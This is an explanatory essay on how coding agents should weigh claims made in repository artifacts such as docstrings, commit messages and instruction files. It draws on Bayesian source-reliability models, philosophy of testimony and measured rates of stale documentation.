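# How much a coding agent should believe what a repository says about itself

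## What a repository says about itself, and how an agent reads it

A software repository holds a project's source code, a record of every change to it, and a good deal of prose about the code. Programmers leave comments beside difficult lines, write a README file for newcomers, attach a message to each change, and discuss bugs in threads. A repository artifact is any text that is kept with a project or attached to it and states something about it. Much of this text is accurate, but some is out of date, and occasionally someone writes something false on purpose.

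More and more of a repository's readers are coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code to complete a software task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model can only produce text, so a surrounding program, the harness, gives it tools to do the rest. Two widely used agents are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. For example, an agent fixing failing tests might run them, read the error messages, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. Almost every step gives the model more repository text, and it has to decide how much of that text to believe.

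### Two routes to the model

A model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Either the harness puts repository text into that window at the start, or the agent fetches it.

At the start, the harness loads the instruction file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads its AGENTS.md files before it does any work. It goes from the project's top folder down to its working folder, takes at most one file from each, and joins them in that order up to a default limit of 32 KiB. Claude Code collects the CLAUDE.md files from its working folder and every folder above it, and by default uses AGENTS.md where it finds none. It loads a subfolder's file later, when the agent first opens something there. Anthropic explains that the combined text arrives as a user message just after the system prompt (the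 standing instructions from the agent's maker). The person's own request also arrives as a user message, so the agent receives a line that some contributor added to CLAUDE.md in the same kind of message as the task.

The agent sees everything else only when it makes a tool call, such as opening a file, searching the code or listing past changes, and the result comes back as tool output. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, point out that the code itself reaches the agent this way, and that models learn to rank tool output below instructions. The same file can reach the agent both ways and look different each time. Claude Code strips certain hidden comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, but Anthropic notes that the agent will see them if it later opens the file with its reading tool.

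### What agents open

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on agents' reading habits. It analyses 94,813 events from 557 real working sessions that developers chose to share. Only 3,033 of those events (3.2%) involved documentation, though a little over half of the sessions had at least one. When agents consulted a document, it was an instruction file in 33.7% of cases and a working note, such as a plan or log that agents write for themselves, in 23.7%. READMEs made up 5.5% and API reference pages 2.3%. The count for instruction files excludes those loaded automatically at the start of a session, so agents' real exposure to them is higher.

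Agents mostly opened these documents on their own initiative (62.5% of consultations) and seldom because something had broken (9.7%). After a failed test, build or command, they read code first in 31.0% of cases and documentation first in 5.4%.

Gao and Chen also looked for sequences of tool calls in which agents checked code against a document, and found none. Agents ran a test within three events of consulting documentation 0.5% of the time, against a base rate of 2.2%. These results are weaker evidence of credulity than they may seem, because a log of tool calls doesn't record comparisons a model makes in its reasoning, and an agent that reads a plan before starting work has nothing to test yet.

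A larger limitation of the study is that Gao and Chen identified documentation by file path, so they did not count comments or docstrings (the short descriptions at the head of a function). These may well be the artifacts agents see most often. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, classified the actions in 143,209 agent runs. For the frontier models they tabulate, reading files made up roughly 23% to 32% of actions, and an agent that reads a source file also reads the comments in it. Agents looked at the project's history less often. The commands git status, git diff and git show together made up about 1% to 11% of actions, and of the three only git show prints a commit message.

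An agent that is told where to find a document may still not look for it. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the web address of each project's contribution policies and told them to consult the policies before starting. The agents began a search in 28.9% of runs.

Some evidence supports having agents skip the prose and read the code, but an agent that ignores all prose will preserve bugs that only the prose reveals. Gloaguen and colleagues ran agents on 438 tasks with and without instruction files. The agents followed the instructions well, but overviews of the repository did not help, and the files raised costs by more than 20%. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) suggests why: a description helped a model only when it supplied something that the code did not show. In one of its test cases, a permission checker went through a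 list of rules in the order supplied and returned the first match. The rules were supposed to apply by priority, with a refusal beating a permission in a tie, but only the written description included this. Prose is therefore most useful to an agent where the code cannot confirm it.

### Who writes what, and what breaks

Compilers reject many malformed programs, tests check that code produces the expected results, and continuous integration runs both automatically whenever someone proposes a change. Treude and Baltes observe in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) that no comparable checks exist for documentation, which people update by hand, when they remember to, and often incompletely.

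| Artifact | Who can write it | What it is usually about | What fails when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Anyone whose code the project accepts, agents included | Why a line exists, a hazard, unfinished work | Nothing; the compiler skips it |
| Docstring | The same people | What a function takes and returns, including units | Nothing, unless it contains an example that the project runs as a test |
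| README | Mostly maintainers, plus contributors whose edits they accept | Purpose, installation, basic use | Usually nothing, until a reader tries a command that no longer works |
| Commit message | Whoever makes the change | What changed and why | Nothing; some projects check its format |
| Issue thread | On most public projects, anyone with an account | Bug reports, guesses at causes, plans | Nothing |
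| Test name | Whoever writes the test | The behaviour that the test should check | Nothing; the test can pass under a false name |
| Instruction file | Maintainers, contributors, generator tools, agents | Commands, conventions, layout, rules for the agent | Nothing at first; a wrong command fails when the agent runs it |

A test name differs from the other items in this list because it is attached to code that runs. A common Python test tool uses the prefix "test_" to find tests but doesn't check what the rest of the name means. A programmer can change the assertion inside a test, forget to update the name, and still see every check pass. The names of variables and functions in ordinary code can become wrong in the same way.

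A commit message describes a single change at the time it was made, and people rarely revise it, so it can remain a correct account of that change long after later changes have undone it. In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had one agent split large patches into small commits, each with a message, then gave the resulting history to other agents repairing bugs. The repair agents used the messages, and the code changes they described, to work out which behaviour to leave unchanged. In one attempt, though, a misleading message conflicted with a correct repair, and the agent kept reconsidering work it had already got right.

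Authorship is hardest to establish for instruction files. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, surveyed 22,854 popular and active repositories and found such files at the top level of 26.3% of them. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements were rules and 29.8% were descriptions; the rest were references such as commands and pointers to other files. About a third of the projects with these files showed traces of a generator, an automatic tool, text shared with other projects, or a first version that an AI tool had helped to commit. Claude Code has a command, /init, that analyses a codebase and drafts a CLAUDE.md from it. The development server of Next.js, a popular web framework, inserts a block of its own. Agents also write more than instruction files, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists the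 traces they leave in commits, issues and pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). An agent reading a repository may therefore be reading an earlier agent's interpretation of the same code.

Code can still do the wrong thing for years, and a test catches only the mistakes its author thought to look for. But running a function shows its actual behavior, which a written description can get wrong.

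### A timeout in two units

Suppose an agent has to make a program wait up to one minute for a slow server. The function that contacts the server has a parameter timeout=30. The function's docstring and the README both give the unit as milliseconds, and one of the tests is named test_timeout_is_milliseconds. But according to a commit message newer than all three, timeouts are now in seconds.

To set a one-minute timeout, the agent should write 60000 if the unit is milliseconds and 60 if it is seconds. Writing 60 when the unit is milliseconds makes the program give up after six hundredths of a second, which somebody will probably notice the same day. Writing 60000 when the unit is seconds lets the program hang for more than sixteen hours, but only when a server stalls, which might not happen for months.

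Where the agent looks determines which of the four texts it sees. It sees the docstring when it reads the function. A search for "timeout" turns up the test name and probably the README. The commit message appears only if the agent checks the history, so a typical agent could easily see all the evidence for milliseconds and none for seconds.

A *claim* is a statement in an artifact that is either true or false of the project, such as "the timeout is in milliseconds." The *evidential weight* of a claim is how much reading it should change the probability the agent assigns to its being true. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely someone would be to write the claim if it were true with how likely they would be to write it if it were false. A docstring from a careful project has more weight than a stranger's guess in an issue thread, and a claim that people would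 be equally likely to write whether or not it was true has no weight.

*Provenance* is the record of who or what produced a text, when, from which version of the code, and with what review. Here it includes the fact that the commit message came last. If the agent could find out, it would also include whether the person who wrote the README had looked at the function or just copied the docstring.

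That last point decides whether the README offers *corroboration*, meaning support from another source that wouldn't be wrong just because the first one was. If the README's author copied the docstring, any mistake in the docstring would carry over, so the two texts count as one piece of evidence. A count of three artifacts to one is therefore not yet an argument for milliseconds.

It is also easy to confuse whether a line in a repository is true, whether the agent should obey it, and whether anything enforces it. The question of obedience doesn't arise for the docstring, which only states a unit. It does arise for "Run npm test before committing", an example from Anthropic's documentation, where truth is hardly at issue. Some lines raise both questions. Xu and Wu's example, "Use print() for progress messages", is phrased as a command but records how the code looked when somebody wrote the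 line. Even a plain command is not automatically enforced. Anthropic describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", so compliance still depends on the model.

Whether an agent should act on a claim without checking it depends on how likely the claim is to be true, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much work a check would take. An agent might reasonably rely on a comment that is 90% likely to be true when choosing a variable name, but check one that is 99% likely to be true before deleting a database.

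The agent could check the timeout's unit by reading the function's body, or by calling the function and timing the wait. Before it does either, how likely should it think it is that the unit is milliseconds, and is that likely enough to write 60000 without checking?

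## How far one report should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the agent a way to work out how likely milliseconds are. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 (even odds) and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

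odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The ratio itself is a simple division:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the claim is true) / P(report, if the claim is false)

Suppose the agent has read only the docstring, and beforehand thought milliseconds and seconds equally likely, so its prior odds on milliseconds are 1. Suppose also that docstrings like this one give milliseconds 90% of the time when the timeout is in milliseconds, and 15% of the time when it is in seconds. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.15, or 6, which raises the odds to 6 and the probability to 6/7, about 0.86. An agent that wrote 60000 on this evidence alone would be wrong about one time in seven.

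The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they describe different situations. In a project whose docstrings seldom mention units, the figures might be 0.3 and 0.05, and a docstring that mentioned milliseconds would still have a ratio of 6.

The even prior was an assumption too, and the code gives some reason to doubt it. The parameter's default is 30, and many network requests take longer than 30 milliseconds, so the default makes more sense in seconds. An agent that noticed this might start with a probability of 0.2 for milliseconds, or odds of 1/4. The docstring, with the same evidential weight as before, would then raise the odds to 1.5 and the probability to only 0.6.

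### When the writer's reliability is unknown

Using the figures 0.9 and 0.15 means assuming that the agent knows how reliable the docstring is, but usually it has to guess that too. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a model of this situation for scientific instruments, which other researchers have since applied to human witnesses.

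The model allows for two kinds of source. With probability r the source is fully reliable, and reports that a claim is true exactly when it is. Otherwise the source is a randomizer, which reports that the claim is true with probability a, whatever the facts. If the claim is true, the agent will get a positive report from any reliable source and from some randomizers, with a total probability of r + a(1 − r). If the claim is false, only a randomizer can produce a positive report, with probability a(1 − r). So:

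likelihood ratio = (r + a(1 − r)) / (a(1 − r))

With r = 0.7 and a = 0.5, this is 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, close to the 6 assumed above.

In a repository, a is the chance that someone who hadn't looked at the code would have written the same thing anyway. For a choice between two units, 0.5 is a natural guess. For the comment "retries seven times", a might be 0.1, since an uninformed writer could have picked many other numbers. The ratio would then be about 24. For "this function is safe to call twice", a might be 0.9, because people write reassuring things by default. The ratio would then be only 3.6. So a specific claim can deserve much more weight than a reassuring one, even when r is the same.

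Bovens and Hartmann also model reports about something that is only a sign of what the reader wants to know, as is often the case with commit messages. "All tests pass" is a report about tests, for example, but an agent may want to know whether the bug is gone. In their numerical example, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, the source has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source reports at random, giving a positive report half the time. The sign appears with probability 0.75 if the hypothesis is true and 0.25 if it is false. A positive report about the sign then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.625, while a positive report about the hypothesis itself from the same source would raise it to 0.75.

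### Why a strange claim costs its author trust

A report is also evidence about the person who made it. If h is the probability of the claim before the report, then after a positive report the probability that the source is reliable is:

hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

Suppose a comment blames a strange failure on a compiler bug. Compilers do have bugs, but the fault is usually in the programmer's own code, so we give the claim a prior of 0.05. With r still at 0.7 and a at 0.5, the agent should respond to the comment by raising its probability for the compiler bug from 0.05 to 0.23 and lowering its probability that the writer is reliable from 0.7 to 0.19.

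Counts make this easier to see. Suppose 2,000 programmers each look at a different failure, and a compiler bug caused 5% of the failures. Of the 1,400 reliable programmers, 70 blame the compiler, all correctly. Of the 600 randomizers, 300 blame the compiler, 15 of them correctly. Of these 370 accusations, 85 (23%) are true and 70 (19%) come from reliable programmers. Reliable programmers rarely blame the compiler because it is rarely at fault, so most of the programmers who blame it are guessing.

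In this model, trust falls whenever the claim's prior is lower than a, and rises whenever it is higher.

| Probability of the claim before the report | After one positive report | Probability that the source is reliable (0.70 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The loss of trust also applies to everything else the same person wrote. When r falls to 0.19, the ratio for an unrelated claim by the author of the compiler comment drops from 5.67 to about 1.5.

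People seem to revise their beliefs in the directions the model predicts. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) reports two experiments with 100 participants each. Participants read that the UK stock market had historically had a 5% chance of crashing in any six-month period, though they themselves put the chance at about 30%. They then read that an economist was completely certain of a crash within six months. Participants came to think a crash was more likely and the economist less reliable. Their trust in the economist recovered when two more economists agreed, as the model also predicts for independent sources.

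The model assumes that a source's reliability doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. That seems right for the timeout, since the agent can't infer from the unit how careful the docstring's author was. The assumption fails for a README that includes the claim "we keep this documentation up to date". The README is probably reliable if that claim is true and probably unreliable if it is false, so the agent can't assess the claim and its source separately.

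### Other ways to model a source

The assumption that a reliable source never makes mistakes causes more trouble, because programmers who are usually right are sometimes wrong. Suppose the agent calls the function, times the wait and finds that the unit is seconds, contrary to the docstring. In the Bovens-Hartmann model, the docstring's author must then be a randomizer, and nothing else that person wrote counts as evidence.

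*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares this model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which places sources on a continuous scale from 0 (always wrong) through 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). The agent spreads its belief over the whole scale, and the likelihood ratio is m/(1 − m), where m is the average reliability under that belief. In the paper's version, an agent with no other information can calculate m by counting past successes and failures. A record equivalent to 17 correct claims and 3 wrong ones gives a ratio of 17/3, which is 5.67 again. One newly discovered mistake lowers it to 17/4, or 4.25. This is a more sensible reaction to a single bad docstring than dismissing its author completely.

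Olsson's scale also covers sources that are wrong more often than chance. This matters in repositories because a docstring that nobody updated after a change of unit gives the old unit every time, not a random one, and someone who knew this could work out the new unit. A writer who intends to deceive isn't random either. The basic Bovens-Hartmann model can't represent either case.

Two older approaches leave reliability outside the calculation. David Schum and Judea Pearl separated the report from the evidence it describes and gave the link between them a fixed strength. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's method, the agent assigns the evidence a new probability, say 0.8, and works out how that changes the probability of the hypothesis. The method includes no rule for choosing the 0.8.

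Merdes and colleagues found that revising trust in a source after every report made little difference compared with keeping it fixed. They simulated agents that received ten reports about one hypothesis from one source, and varied the source's true accuracy from 0 to 1. Some agents updated their trust by the Bovens-Hartmann or Olsson rules after each report, while another kept its trust at 0.66. When the agents started with no idea whether the hypothesis was true, all three methods produced almost equally accurate beliefs. None of the agents could recognise a source that was always wrong, because an agent that starts with mild trust receives only consistent reports and becomes more confident. Giving the agents the true base rate of the hypothesis improved their estimates of the source but did comparatively little for the accuracy of their beliefs.

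Merdes and colleagues trace the problem to what they call expectation-based updating, in which the agent judges a source by whether its reports fit what the agent already believes. The alternative, outcome-based updating, compares the source's past reports with what turned out to be true. They conclude that neither model can produce a good estimate of reliability without a track record.

Coding agents are better placed than the simulated agents because they can often check a report by running the code. They seem to do this rarely, since Gao and Chen rarely saw agents run a test after reading the documentation. The simulations also covered only repeated reports on a single question, whereas one author in a repository makes many different claims, some of them easy to check. An agent that tests two or three of the easy ones gains some evidence of how reliable the author's other claims are.

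### Trust by default, or trust with grounds

An agent still needs a value for r before it has checked anything, and philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about when a hearer may start with a high one. David Hume thought people needed testimony, and Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes his remark that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful". But Hume also thought our confidence in it had to come from experience of reports turning out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the modern version of this position, in which a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable and no outstanding reason for doubt. The positive reasons can't themselves rest on testimony.

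Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. On this view, hearers may believe a speaker unless they have a reason not to. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady defended a similar position in 1992. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, his most important target was Hume's attempt to base trust in testimony on induction.

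Coady argued that nobody could collect the evidence that Hume's view requires. To confirm that Alice tells the truth, I may have to ask Bill, and then I may have to ask Carly about Bill. Nobody has time to check everything in person. Some of Hume's successors reply that a hearer only needs grounds for trusting this speaker on this subject. But a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger.

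Critics of Reid's view cite an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English, and it records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to believe or doubt the notebook. The critics argue that a presumption in favour of testimony is too broad if it covers this case.

A docstring by an unknown contributor is like the notebook in that the agent may be unable to question its author. The traveller can watch the stranger hesitate, ask a follow-up question, or ask how the stranger knows. The docstring's author may have left the project years ago, and wasn't answering this agent's question. Unlike the finder of the notebook, the agent knows a good deal about docstrings in general, including who writes them and why, and it may be able to see that a second programmer reviewed this one. Hume asked for grounds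 like these, but Coady's complaint about circularity still applies to some of them, because what a language model has learned about the accuracy of documentation comes partly from reading what people have written about it. Checking the docstring by running the function avoids this circularity.

In the timeout example, Reid's view lets the agent accept that the value is in milliseconds as long as it has no reason for doubt. The newer commit message is such a reason, but only for an agent that has seen it. If nothing more were required, an agent would be entitled to believe claims it would have doubted had it read further. Some of Reid's successors avoid this by requiring hearers to stay alert for reasons to doubt. For a coding agent, that would mean at least a quick look at recent changes to the relevant line.

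Merdes and colleagues point out that in the full Bovens-Hartmann model, the initial estimate of a source's reliability keeps its influence as reports accumulate, unlike an initial opinion about the hypothesis. An agent that starts out too trusting therefore can't correct itself just by reading more from the same source.

When the code can settle a claim, such as the timeout's unit, an agent can easily meet Hume's demand and has no good reason to fall back on a presumption. The demand is harder to meet for a comment that explains why a line exists, because there may be nothing to run. An agent that set r to zero until it had proof would get a likelihood ratio of 1 and learn nothing from the comment. Some presumption in the author's favour seems unavoidable there, but it should be weaker when a mistake would do serious harm.

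### How people weigh a source

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how much a reader's opinion of a source changes the effect of its words. They gave Yale students short articles on four current controversies, attributing the same text to different sources for different students. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. About 94% of the students considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% considered *Pravda* trustworthy.

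The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Right after reading, the net share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position was 23.0% for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones. The submarine article produced a net change of 36% under Oppenheimer's name and none under *Pravda*'s, though for an article about the future of cinemas the distrusted source produced slightly more change. The source's name mostly affected what students accepted, since they learned the facts about equally well either way, answering 84.0% of the factual questions correctly for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones.

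Four weeks later the difference in opinion had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points, while agreement with the distrusted ones had grown by 7.4. Hovland and Weiss called this a sleeper effect, a term from earlier research by Hovland and others. They thought that over time people became less likely to connect what they had read with its writer, so the reason for rejecting it no longer came to mind. They had no neutral source for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether trusted sources had increased agreement or distrusted ones had reduced it.

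Coding agents could lose track of sources in a similar way, though for a mechanical reason. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's guess in an issue thread and copies the conclusion into a plan without its source. A later session that opens the plan will find the guess stated as fact in what looks like the agent's own notes. Gao and Chen found that agents consult such notes often. Whether language models discount a weak source when it is still named is a separate empirical question.

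Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, give a broader account of how people protect themselves from misinformation. They distinguish vigilance towards the source from vigilance towards the content. A reliable source must have accurate information (competence) and want to share it (benevolence). The same person can be competent on one topic and not on another. People who are vigilant towards the content check whether a message fits with what they already believe, and Sperber and colleagues argue that they do much of this automatically while working out what the message means.

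When a message contradicts an existing belief, the hearer's response depends on how confident they are in the source and in the belief. People reject a drunk's report of a white elephant around the corner. Someone who thought Gil was in his early twenties will believe him when he says he is 29. A hearer who is confident in both the source and the belief has to become less confident in one of them. The Bovens-Hartmann equations represent the same conflict numerically. The claim's prior represents vigilance towards the content, r represents vigilance towards the source, and a surprising report changes both values. In the timeout example, an agent that questioned a 30-millisecond default would be exercising vigilance towards the content.

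Sperber and colleagues argue that people always pay some attention to whether they should trust what they hear, rather than trusting by default and becoming critical only when something seems wrong. Without that attention, they wouldn't notice that something was wrong. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide because everybody keeps a casual eye on everybody else. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had produced evidence for default belief. Participants in his experiments read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then learned whether each was true or false. If the experimenters distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. But it made no difference to the participants whether a statement about a Monishna was false. When Uri Hasson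 and colleagues later used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013), Sperber went further and argued that testimony is reliable largely because audiences check it, a claim the philosopher Kourken Michaelian had questioned. If Sperber is right, this is worrying for repositories, because someone who writes a wrong comment may never find out, while a colleague who gives wrong answers in a meeting will soon hear about it. If most readers are agents that neither check comments nor complain about them, people will have even less reason to keep comments accurate.

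### Where the numbers come from

Nobody measured the 0.9 and 0.15 in the timeout example, or the 0.7 for r. These inputs are guesses, so the results are guesses too, though the decimal places may make them look more reliable. Merdes and colleagues raise a version of this problem for science in general. They cite the philosopher James Hawthorne's point that Bayesian reasoning depends on a scientific community agreeing about the likelihoods, and that without a solid basis for agreement its conclusions are unsettled.

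One reply is that likelihoods can be measured. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) describes a simple model that needs only two figures for each source: how often it gives a positive report when the hypothesis is true, and how often it does so when the hypothesis is false. Researchers have established both for many medical tests, so a doctor doesn't have to learn a pregnancy test's reliability from experience. Researchers could do the same for docstrings by comparing a large sample with the code, which would give an agent a reasonable starting figure for an unfamiliar project.

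An error rate isn't a likelihood ratio. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 functions with documented timeouts, 200 in milliseconds and 800 in seconds. Docstrings give milliseconds for 180 of the 200 and, wrongly, for 120 of the 800. These rates are the 0.9 and 0.15 of the original example, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Of the 300 docstrings that give milliseconds, 120 are wrong, an error rate of 40%. If the functions had been split evenly between the two units, the same rates would have produced an error rate of about 14%. An agent can therefore use a published error rate to decide how far to trust a docstring only in projects that resemble the sample. To get a ratio it can use elsewhere, the agent also needs to know how common each unit was in the sample.

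Rough numbers can still be good enough for a decision. If r is anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and a is 0.5, the docstring's likelihood ratio is between 3 and 19, which raises an even prior to between 0.75 and 0.95. If an anonymous guess in an issue thread has a ratio between 1 and 2, the docstring is stronger evidence even at the low end of its wide range. But even at 0.95, there is a 5% chance that 60000 would let the program hang for sixteen hours, and the agent could settle the question by reading the body of one function.

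## How often each kind of artifact is wrong

An agent needs an initial estimate of how often each kind of artifact is wrong, so that it can decide which claims to check and how much to believe those that are slow or impossible to check. It hardly needs one for a docstring when it can read the function's body. Researchers have measured error rates for several kinds of artifact, but they counted different things, and some of their most quotable figures don't measure the chance that a given claim is false.

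### Four kinds of error

Suppose the docstring in the timeout example says milliseconds, but the unit is really seconds. The docstring may have been *wrong when written*, because its author guessed the unit or copied it from a similar function. It may be *stale*, because the unit was milliseconds until somebody changed it. Or it may be *right about intent but wrong about behaviour*, because the project meant the function to take milliseconds and a bug makes it count in seconds. In that case, the function may need fixing rather than the docstring.

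A docstring that only said "how long to wait" would be *vague*. It would be true in either unit, so its likelihood ratio would be about 1, and its only harm would be wasting the reader's time.

A mismatch between documentation and code seldom shows by itself which kind of error it is. *CASCADE* (2026) gives the example of documentation that wrongly implies a method ignores case, so a reader would expect "HELLO World!" to count as starting with "hell". The method may once have ignored case, or somebody may have forgotten to write that part. The project's history could settle this. Most automatic checkers look for only one kind of error and miss the rest. The rates below don't cover deliberate falsehoods.

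### Names that have disappeared

The largest measurements cover only claims that something with a particular name exists in the code. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) introduces DOCER, a tool that checks such claims in READMEs and in wikis, the extra documentation pages GitHub hosts alongside a project.

DOCER uses text patterns to extract everything in a document that looks like the name of a function, class, variable or similar element. It then counts exact matches for each name in the code at the time of the document's last update and in the current code. If the count has fallen from one or more to zero, DOCER flags the reference as stale. For example, an installation page in Google's glog project mentioned DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE, which appeared once in the code at the time of the page's last update. A commit in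 June 2018 renamed it, and the count dropped to zero.

The older snapshot stops DOCER from flagging every word that merely looks like code, because DOCER only flags names that have since disappeared. This also means it can't detect a name that was wrong when written. A minor edit can also hide an outdated name. If somebody fixes a typo in a README today, today's code becomes the older snapshot, and a function removed last year is absent from both snapshots.

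Tan and colleagues ran DOCER on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and on 2,279 projects from Google, using lists they collected in June 2022. In the popular projects, 3.9% of 201,852 references were stale, and they had been stale for 4.7 years on average. At least one stale reference appeared in 19.2% of the documents and 28.9% of the projects. In Google's projects, the figures were 2.7% of references, 9.7% of documents and 5.4% of projects. In a separate analysis of the full history of 800 popular projects, 12.3% of references had been stale at some point.

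The researchers also notified 15 active Google projects of stale references. Four projects agreed, four called the reports false alarms, and seven had not replied. In one of the false alarms, the code no longer had a build option, but the documentation was still useful to people with several versions of Python installed.

In June 2026 Treude and Baltes applied DOCER's extraction rules, unchanged, to 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories, randomly sampled from 4,420 that had such files. They compared the code at the time of the study with the code at each file's first commit, whereas Tan and colleagues had used the last update as the older snapshot. DOCER extracted 29,454 candidate names, of which 18,048 existed in the code at the first commit. By the time of the study, 230 of those (1.27%) had disappeared. They came from 82 repositories, or 23.0% of the sample (95% confidence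 interval 18.8% to 27.2%).

The rate differed little between file types. It was 1.42% for CLAUDE.md, 1.04% for AGENTS.md and 1.42% for GitHub Copilot's instruction files, but Treude and Baltes did not test the differences for statistical significance. The missing items included a function called runDAGs in the dagu project and a conversion script in mistral.rs.

One of the two researchers then inspected 50 of the flagged references by hand. Of these, 32 were stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The false alarms were mostly ordinary words that had once happened to appear in the code. If the same proportion held for all 230 flagged references, about 147 would be stale, and the rate would fall from 1.27% to about 0.8%. A sample of 50 is small, though, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from half to three quarters.

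Other features of the method push the estimate down. It misses references to anything developers created after the file's first commit and later removed. It also discards names that were never in the code. Most of those are probably ordinary words, but they would include any function that an AI tool invented while drafting the file. The 1.27% is therefore probably too high as a rate of vanished names among those DOCER could check, and too low as a rate of wrong names in general. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that existing checkers can find stale instructions, not as a precise measure of how common they are.

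### Why 23% is not the chance that a line is wrong

The 23.0% and 1.27% figures describe the same 230 references. An agent that assumed each name in one of these files had a 23% chance of being stale would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 18.

The figure for repositories is so much higher because each repository contains many references that could be stale, with an average of about 51 checkable ones in the sample. If every repository had 51 references, each with an independent 1.27% chance of being stale, 48% of repositories would contain at least one stale reference. The actual share was lower partly because stale references cluster. The affected repositories had 2.8 each on average, and one had 20. Repositories also differ in how much documentation they have, which lowers the share further.

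A project can therefore look worse just because it has more documentation. The share of projects affected was more than five times as high among the popular projects that Tan and colleagues examined as among Google's, but the share of stale references was only about one and a half times as high. Google's projects had a higher rate per document (9.7%) than per project (5.4%), which can only happen if the stale documents are concentrated in a few projects with many pages.

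The repository figure is useful to a maintainer deciding whether to run a checker, but an agent about to call a function named in AGENTS.md needs the figure for references. Stale names also cluster, so finding one is a reason to be more suspicious of the other names in the same project. The median affected repository had only one stale name, though, so the added suspicion should be modest.

### Files that nobody edits

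Xu and Wu also cite a finding that, across 441 company repositories, nobody had edited 73.8% of the AI configuration files since adding them. It comes from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied private repositories belonging to 27 companies.

Only 217 of the 441 repositories contained any of these files, with 1,046 between them. The files included instruction files, tool settings, reusable commands and definitions of specialised agents. The researchers tracked changes from January 2025 to February 2026, so files added near the end had little time to need an edit.

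An unmodified file can still be correct. "Run npm test before committing" stays correct for as long as the project uses that command. The 73.8% figure shows that most teams don't maintain these files, but Treude and Baltes's results suggest that most of the names in them remain valid anyway, at least in public repositories over the short time that instruction files have existed.

Teams that maintain their files still leave some statements out of date. Xu and Wu describe a file for agents at the database company Supabase that listed the dashboard's version of React, a library for building interfaces, as 18 for 13 days after the team had moved to version 19. In the repository of OpenAI's Codex, an AGENTS.md file included for 24 days an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. A search for names that no longer exist in the repository would probably miss the React line, because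 the dashboard still used React. The same is true of the timeout, because the parameter is still called timeout whatever its unit.

### Comments and docstrings

Comments and docstrings mostly describe behaviour, so checking them requires understanding the code. Researchers now often use language models for this, and the results depend heavily on how they ask. *DocPrism* (2025) tested models on functions from 20 open-source codebases in four programming languages. With standard prompts, the models flagged 90% to 97% of the functions as inconsistent with their documentation. A more careful procedure reduced this to 14% to 19%. Some of these flags may be false alarms, so neither range measures how often the documentation is wrong.

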